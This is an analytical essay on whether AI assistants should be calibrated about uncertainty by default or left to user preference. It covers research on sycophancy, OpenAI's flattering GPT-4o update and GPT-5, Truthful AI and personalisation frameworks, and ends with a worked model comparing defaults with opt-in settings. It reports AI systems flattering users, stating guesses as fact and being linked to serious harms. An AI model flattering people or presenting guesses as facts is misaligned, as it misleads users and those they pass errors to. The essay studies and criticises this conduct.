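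People may also value calibration more after an assistant has misled them, but there is little evidence for this. In the SINTEF survey, participants who had asked for more reliability had often noticed errors. We can't tell whether the errors changed their preferences or careful people notice more errors. Researchers could test this directly by showing people which of an assistant's earlier answers to them were wrong, then letting them choose between a confident version of the assistant and a calibrated one.

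Even if experience changes people's minds, many users will never have it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites research showing that users rarely verify answers systematically and tend to trust answers with references, even fabricated ones.

People may recognize flattery more easily than a factual error, at least when prompted to look for it. In an experiment reported in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants answered a questionnaire designed to detect sycophancy. They rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher for sycophancy than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, which gave no such prompt, many participants mistook sycophancy for fairness.

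### Do ratings predict who stays?

Most of this research asks people what they think of a reply or whether they intend to come back, but companies can observe whether they do. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, based on four OpenAI employees' accounts, that users who tested the flattering update of April 2025 liked it and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. In this case, users' ratings were consistent with their short-term behavior.

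Neither predicted the public reaction. Within days of the release, OpenAI's most vocal users were complaining about the flattery. They may not have been typical, since people who enjoyed the praise had less reason to post about it. Because OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly, we don't know whether it would have kept more users over six months. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

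GPT-4o's longer history supports the objection more strongly. To Vima reports that OpenAI trained updates to the model on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred, and that people inside the company credited that training with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI was also improving ChatGPT in other ways then, so the training may not explain all of the growth. The training may have made the model more popular without making it much more capable. According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted by ziyunli, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on these preferences showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning.

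In the longest randomized study of flattery, which lasted three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group without one. They asked those with an AI to have 12 conversations with it about personal problems. People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI from the start, and this feeling grew over time. But they also became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), so users who stay for the flattery aren't necessarily better off.

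About 16% of the people assigned to an AI did not complete all 12 conversations, with no significant difference between the three versions. This is weaker evidence on retention than it seems, because participants were paid for their time and received a $10 bonus for finishing. It shows that people will put up with a challenging assistant for three weeks when paid, but not that they would open the app on their own.

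The closest thing to a real-world test is the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction, but did not report how many users stayed.

ChatGPT's total usage kept growing, from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 (Hill and Valentino-DeVries) to 900 million in February 2026 (*The Inference Bottleneck*, 2026). A less sycophantic default clearly didn't cause a mass departure. But OpenAI had also made concessions to users who missed GPT-4o, and ChatGPT might have grown faster with a more flattering model.

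Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. His goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

Users' complaints about GPT-5 may have had little to do with calibration. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that 27.2% of posts on a Reddit forum in the week after the launch complained about the new version, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30.5% of these complaints involved emotional engagement with the chatbot, which accounts for only about 1.8% of ChatGPT use. Forum posters aren't representative of all users, but the difference suggests that much of the anger came from a small group who had lost something like a companion.

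Evaluators at Surge AI, a data-labeling company, found sycophancy problems in 9% of GPT-4o's responses and 2% of GPT-5's. They sometimes found GPT-5 too detached, and criticized both models for offering solutions when the user just wanted to vent. A developer could make a model warmer and slower to offer solutions without making it less honest about what it doesn't know.

A long randomized trial would be far more informative than any of this. OpenAI could give one random sample of new accounts a default that hedges only when the model's confidence is low, and give another sample a default that is also less agreeable. After six months, it could publish how many people in each group still used ChatGPT, how many had changed the setting and how many paid for a subscription.

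### The competitive problem

Even if most users would accept a calibrated default, a company might hesitate to introduce one if its competitors don't. Suppose two companies have 100 users each, and ten of each company's users would leave a calibrated assistant if the other company offered a flattering one. If only one company switches to a calibrated assistant, it will have 90 users and its competitor 110. If both switch, each keeps its 100, because neither offers a flattering alternative. Each company therefore has more users if it keeps its assistant flattering, whatever the other does, even if both would prefer a market where all assistants were calibrated.

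Cheng and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that market forces alone are unlikely to reduce sycophancy. The reasoning is sound, but the conclusion depends on how many people would leave, and that number is a guess. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 20% said they would switch to a competitor, and 14.5% said they would stop using AI tools altogether. These customers don't seem very loyal, but a price rise is much easier to notice than a few more uses of "probably", and people often don't do what they say in surveys.

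Flattery also has costs for the company, but they arrive later than the extra users, so a company that tracks only daily users will miss them at first. By early 2026, OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. Critics linked GPT-4o's flattery to such harms. To Vima reports that OpenAI told staff it was retiring the model partly because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain.

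Business customers could have a stronger reason than consumers to keep a calibrated default, because an employer that buys an assistant for its staff pays for the mistakes, while the employees enjoy the praise. If calibration prevents one mistake in every thousand answers and the average mistake costs $200, it is worth 20 cents per answer to the employer. A developer could charge businesses for calibration, and a reputation for reliability might then help it sell to consumers too.

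Whether users would keep a calibrated default is conjecture. OpenAI had more than nine million paying business customers in early 2026, according to *The Inference Bottleneck*, but that number doesn't show why they bought the product or whether they would pay extra for better calibration. ChatGPT also brought in about two thirds of the company's revenue, with a growing share from consumer subscriptions, so individual users' preferences still matter a lot. When Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 amid growing competition from Google, he called for improvements in speed, reliability and personalization in a memo, AP reported. Reliability could mean fewer wrong answers or, just as easily, fewer outages.

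## What should be fixed, what should be a default, and what should be left to the user?

Developers would still have to decide whether to offer a flattering assistant even if most users wanted to keep one. People can enjoy a product that misinforms them, and they repeat its errors to others who never chose to use it. Some researchers want truthful answers that express appropriate uncertainty to be standard. Others argue that no company should make that choice for its users. A compromise is to guarantee a minimum of accuracy and honesty and let each user choose the style.

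### The case for a careful default

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. It calls truthfulness "a reasonable default" and would allow only tightly controlled exceptions, such as undercover police work with a court order.

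This standard concerns truth rather than calibration, but the two overlap. If an assistant identifies a pill from a blurry photograph and states its guess as fact, the reply is probably negligent. Labeling the identification as a guess would probably make the reply acceptable, since Evans and colleagues would let an AI system express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat.

They chose truthfulness over honesty, which they define as saying only what one believes, partly because outsiders can check statements more easily than beliefs. Outsiders can also check calibration, since they need only the stated confidence and the right answer.

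Their main argument is that people lose out whether or not they believe a false statement. Suppose an insurer's assistant wrongly tells a patient that the policy doesn't cover an expensive but effective treatment. A patient who believes it may go without the treatment. A patient who distrusts the assistant will also ignore it when it is right, because they can't tell its true statements from its false ones. Patients could check every answer, but the effort grows with each one, whereas much of the effort of a truthfulness standard comes at the start.

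Errors also spread from users to other people. Evans and colleagues describe how someone might repeat an AI system's false claim, a Wikipedia article might cite that person, and an author might use the article to research a book. The book's readers can't protect themselves by changing a setting in an assistant they never used.

Suppose each person in an office picks up ten false beliefs a month from an assistant and ten more from colleagues, who got them from their own assistants. If one person turns on a setting that halves the assistant's confident errors, that person avoids five of the 20. If the same behavior is the default for everyone, each person avoids ten, because colleagues also pass on fewer errors.

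Some benefits of truthful AI don't require everyone to have it. A careful scientist can't rely on literature reviews from an assistant trained on average users' ratings, since those users may reward bold claims, but a laboratory could solve this by setting up its own assistant. Better-informed voting, however, requires truthful answers in most of the places where people learn about politics. The argument for a default is therefore strongest where people depend on what others believe.

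Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote *Truthful AI*, argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that both good and poor judgment can perpetuate themselves. People often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough, but those with poor methods of finding it may be unable to tell which methods are better. A user who has come to believe an assistant's confident errors would therefore have trouble seeing the need for a careful setting.

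People who see a model's faults in their own field can become wary of trusting it in others. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026), a software engineer, dislikes how models write code by default and is therefore reluctant to trust them in accounting or law, where the same faults would be harder to spot.

A default can't make users care about accuracy, however. *AI for epistemics* suggests that motivating people to seek accuracy may be the largest part of improving what they collectively believe. If so, users who lack that motivation are unlikely to turn on an opt-in setting. With a default, they will see "I'm not sure" but ignore it.

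### The case for user control

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that training a model on people's ratings of its replies already tailors it to those people. Early projects had few raters. In one, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another, about 20 workers supplied 80%. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Training on millions of users' comparisons, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, avoids relying on a few raters but still produces one standard style for everyone.

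One style can't suit everyone, because people expect different things from a conversation and already know different things. When asked what a wedding looks like, an early OpenAI system gave mainly Western examples. Similarly, a hedge that sounds honest to one person may sound evasive to another. Kirk and colleagues argue that users who can adapt a model to their own goals and values gain autonomy and get more useful answers.

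ChatGPT's reach makes this argument more pressing, since a small change in its default manner affects how a large part of humanity gets information. OpenAI writes that it doesn't want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few. But in May 2026 it replaced the default model for all ChatGPT users with one it described as more accurate and more personal, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Paying users could keep the previous model for three months, and Axios mentions no such option for free users. Few people would object to more accuracy, but OpenAI could make ChatGPT more flattering in the same way.

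Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that user control has drawbacks. Users must do unpaid work to teach a model what they want, and the burden may be heaviest for minorities whom the standard version serves badly. Personalization can also reinforce people's existing beliefs. The system that described Western weddings also tended to accept whatever assumptions a question contained. The SINTEF researchers worried that people who set up an assistant themselves may trust it more than its accuracy justifies.

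A personalized assistant may also hold people to preferences they have outgrown. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that a system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to the person a user may become. A student who wanted simple, confident explanations at 16 could still be getting them at 20, when the simplifications have started to matter. Updating the system's model of the user faster could partly offset this.

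### A fixed minimum with free choice of style

Kirk and colleagues propose limiting users' choices with three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can never override a higher one. For example, a user could have a rude or sarcastic assistant but not a racist one. They would leave attributes such as tone and style almost entirely to the user, because these choices make assistants more useful and create few risks.

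They don't say where calibration belongs. The last column of the table shows one way to fit it in.

| Who sets the rule | Example | Can the user override it? | Possible role for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers, with the model's developer responsible for compliance | No terrorist content or threats of violence | No | None, unless a law requires it |
| The developer, or a company that builds an application on the model | Several viewpoints on contentious topics | No | A minimum standard of accuracy and honesty |
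| The user | Tone, length and formality | Yes | How the assistant words its doubts |

Under the compromise, users could choose how the assistant expresses uncertainty, for example with "I'm 60% sure" or "I think so, but check", but they couldn't turn off the company's guarantee that the assistant doesn't present a guess as a fact.

However, the company can lower such a minimum whenever it likes. This applies to OpenAI's promise that customization won't override its more important rules. In October 2025, the company ranked routine expressions of uncertainty below those rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers have little independent guidance for writing such rules, and identifies eight open problems.

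Independent testing would make it harder for a company to quietly lower the minimum. In Forethought's essay, Finnveden suggests that outside evaluators publish what share of an assistant's statements are clearly true, debatable or clearly false, and how often it contradicts itself when talking to different audiences. Counting contradictions would show whether a cheerful preset gives different facts from a formal one. Evaluators could also test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after discussing it with the assistant. Good reports would also help people choose between assistants. *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that getting people to trust the right tools for finding the truth will eventually be harder than building useful ones.

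Someone has to decide what counts as true, and they could abuse that power. Evans and colleagues compare the worst case to the "Ministry of Truth" in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They suggest having several evaluators so that no single group controls the verdict, and letting AI systems state unorthodox views with a caveat. Finnveden warns that a law against blatant falsehoods could become a political tool. Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by testing calibration on questions with settled answers, such as drug doses and filing deadlines, though they would then learn less about how assistants handle politics.

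### Is a careful default paternalistic?

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the Oxford philosopher Koralus (2025) objects to steering people by designing the choices in front of them, even with good intentions. Koralus fears that AI could extend this practice from a few decisions, such as joining a pension plan, to almost any decision people discuss with an assistant.

The objection is mainly about how a default affects people's ability to learn, rather than whether it is correct today. For much of the 20th century, many employees in Europe and the United States had pensions that required little decision-making. Accepting whatever the employer provided made sense until people had to plan for themselves. Koralus asks whether automatic enrollment keeps people just as passive, and so leaves them unprepared for the next change.

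A careful assistant could have a similar effect, because people who get used to seeing doubts flagged may stop checking answers without a flag. In one of the experiments on displaying uncertainty, some markings led people to search the web less.

In a 2016 book that Koralus quotes, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that choices are always arranged in some way, so objecting to such arrangements in general is pointless. Opt-in, opt-out and forced choice are all examples. Koralus answers that choices can have a form that nobody designed, just as many old cities grew without a planner.

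That answer doesn't suit AI assistants well, because a company trains each one and chooses its standard personality. If OpenAI stopped deciding how certain ChatGPT should sound, its other training choices would still determine this indirectly, just as training on user ratings contributed to the flattery of April 2025. Sunstein is therefore right that an assistant must have some default, but this doesn't tell the developer which one to choose or justify a bad one. Koralus also accepts that defaults don't automatically undermine autonomy, since people may face too many choices to consider them all.

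A calibrated default is easier to defend than most nudges. Automatic enrollment, for example, moves people toward a particular decision, while "I'm about 60% sure" gives them information and leaves the decision to them. An overconfident assistant interferes more because it hides a doubt that might have changed the user's mind. Abstention is more open to the charge of paternalism, since the assistant withholds a guess that the user might want. To reduce that problem, the assistant could by default say that it doesn't know and offer its best guess on request.

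OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its October 2026 Spec. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can mention that they might regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision.

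Koralus's objection is more serious when the steering differs from person to person. If one shopper sees a warning about sugar and another doesn't, they have no shared experience to draw on if they want to question the policy. This problem arises when a hidden system decides which users need more caution, and a published default that applies to everyone avoids it.

### When personalization makes an answer worse

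Under the October 2026 Spec, according to KIberblick, users should never have to wonder whether personalization made an answer worse. This principle could settle many disputes about what users may change. The model should also explain fully and correctly how it used stored information if a user asks, and it shouldn't use that information just because it's available.

Users can hardly check whether personalization affects accuracy because they see only one reply. They can ask the model what influenced its answer, but its explanation may be wrong. OpenAI could check much more reliably by comparing the model's error rates on a large sample of questions with and without personalization, and it could publish both rates.

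The principle also depends on what "better" means. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) compares routers, which choose among replies from different models, with always using the single model that users liked best on average. A router given only the prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against that model, while one also given the user's preferences reached 65%. But the second router chose models with lower average scores on standard tests.

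Personalization clearly produced replies that users like more, but it may have made them less accurate, though a model with a lower average score isn't necessarily wrong on a given question. The win rates are also predictions from estimated preferences, not choices that people made after using the answers.

The principle protects users only if "better" includes accuracy, because people can usually tell whether they like a reply but often can't tell whether it is right. Then ChatGPT could shorten its replies for a user who likes decisive answers, but not by leaving out a doubt that would change what the user does. This need not make users much less satisfied. Zervas found that describing the user's preferences in the prompt of a single model worked about as well as choosing among models, so a company can adapt a reply to the user without switching to a weaker model.

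### Five arrangements

A fixed minimum requires a number the developer can test. For example, it could require that no style raise the share of confident wrong answers by more than one percentage point over the standard style. If about 10% of answers are confidently wrong, a tester needs roughly 7,000 questions per style to measure the difference to within one point, or fewer if they compare the styles question by question. The minimum fails if the developer sets it too low or trains each style to do well only on the test questions.

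A fixed minimum must also leave room for harmless falsehoods. Evans and colleagues would let an assistant tell a story if it first announced that it was doing so, although the announcement wouldn't cover a false claim made a week later. White lies are harder to accommodate because they work only on someone who believes them. If a user wanted reassurance about a bad haircut, the assistant could only offer a sincere compliment about something else.

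An overridable default lets people who find hedges annoying, such as someone practicing for a quiz, turn them off. This approach fails if users turn the caution off by accident, for instance by picking a chattier style. The switch should therefore control only how the assistant expresses uncertainty, with a label that makes clear what the user will lose, such as "The assistant will stop telling you when it is guessing." The setting should also expire, since someone who wants bold answers for trivia probably doesn't want them months later for a tax return.

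Requiring users to choose at sign-up avoids presuming what they want. But Koralus points out that it delays them until they answer, and that the order of the options can still steer them. A more serious problem is that new users have little basis for choosing, because they haven't yet relied on one of the assistant's mistakes. In the search experiment, people were far more willing to keep Bing after they had used it, which suggests that a developer should ask after a few weeks instead. Even then, many users might pick the option with the more attractive name.

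With automatic caution, the system detects high-stakes questions and treats them differently. Evans and colleagues recommend extra safeguards or independent checks in such cases, even for a truthful AI. KIberblick cites an example from OpenAI's Spec in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed. That trigger works well because it is specific and because changed details are a common sign of fraud.

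Detecting high stakes in ordinary questions is much harder. A wrong answer to "How long does cooked rice keep?" can cause food poisoning, though the question sounds trivial. Suppose 5% of questions are high-stakes, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 questions, it flags 45 high-stakes ones and 95 others. About two thirds of its warnings are unnecessary, and users may learn to ignore them.

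The developer must also decide what the detector should change. High stakes are a good reason for the assistant to require more certainty before answering, or to recommend a pharmacist, but they shouldn't change the confidence it states. An assistant that is 90% sure of a dose should say so and tell the user that 90% isn't enough.

Schools and employers can set defaults for the people who use their assistants. They often know the subject better than the user and have reason to care about mistakes. A hospital can require its assistant to name a source for every dose, and a school can have its tutor admit uncertainty but still refuse to write a student's essay. Kirk and colleagues note that a company that gives its staff full control over a model takes a commercial risk, since employees could use it to write abusive messages.

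An organization's interests can also conflict with those of its users. A retailer might prefer a sales assistant that never sounds unsure about its products. An earlier version of OpenAI's Spec, reproduced on the Chinese programming site CSDN, encourages but doesn't require administrators of organizations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow its limits on customization. OpenAI adds that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. That is little help to an employee who is allowed to use only the company's assistant, or to a pupil who doesn't know that the school has customized its assistant.

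### How much more an opt-in setting must help

A calculation shows what a developer gives up by making calibration optional. The benefit of each arrangement is the share of users it reaches multiplied by their average gain. A gain of 1 means a user avoids all the harm that overconfident answers would otherwise cause them. The gains below are invented for illustration.

The uptake figures of 7% and 24% are the shares of ChatGPT Plus subscribers who used reasoning on a given day before and after GPT-5 launched. The 24% figure is a high estimate for an opt-in setting, because it includes people for whom the system chose reasoning.

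| Arrangement | Share reached | Gain per person | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful default that 10% switch off | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Opt-in setting, low uptake | 7% | 1 | 0.07 |
| Opt-in setting, high uptake | 24% | 1 | 0.24 |

To match the default, the opt-in setting would need a gain per user of 0.45/0.07 = 6.4 at low uptake or 0.45/0.24 = 1.9 at high uptake, which is about 13 times or almost four times the default's gain. Neither is possible here, because a gain above 1 would mean avoiding more than all of the harm. Even a setting that avoided all of the harm would need an uptake of 45%. If users were forced to choose at sign-up and the careful option worked only as well as the default, 90% of them would have to pick it.

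So far, the calculation assumes that everyone suffers equally from overconfident answers. If the people who opt in suffer more than average, the setting does more good than its uptake suggests.

| Harm to those who opt in, compared with the average user | Benefit at 7% uptake | Benefit at 24% uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 0.035 | 0.12 |
| The same | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Twice as much | 0.14 | 0.48 |
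| Three times as much | 0.21 | 0.72 |

At 24% uptake, a perfect opt-in setting narrowly beats the default if its users suffer twice as much harm as average. At 7%, they would have to suffer more than six times the average. Their harm could be that high if most of them are doctors or lawyers whose mistakes affect many others. But people who opt in tend to be skeptical already, so they could also suffer less harm than average.

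The default's benefit also depends on who switches it off. If the 10% who do so suffer twice as much harm as average, the benefit falls from 0.45 to 0.40. If they suffer half as much, for example because they check their answers anyway, it rises to 0.475.

A developer can also offer both a careful default and a stronger optional setting. If 10% of users switch the default off, 7% choose the stronger setting, and everyone suffers equally, the benefit is 0.83 × 0.5 + 0.07 × 1 = 0.485, slightly more than the default provides alone. If 24% choose the stronger setting, the benefit is 0.57.

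Mistakes in a default also affect more users. If a developer misjudges the wording and its assistant hedges on everything, the average gain for those using it might be −0.2, because they ignore good answers. The overall benefit would be −0.18 if this were a default that 10% switch off, compared with −0.014 if it were an opt-in setting with 7% uptake. This is a good reason to try a new default on a small random group of users before giving it to everyone.
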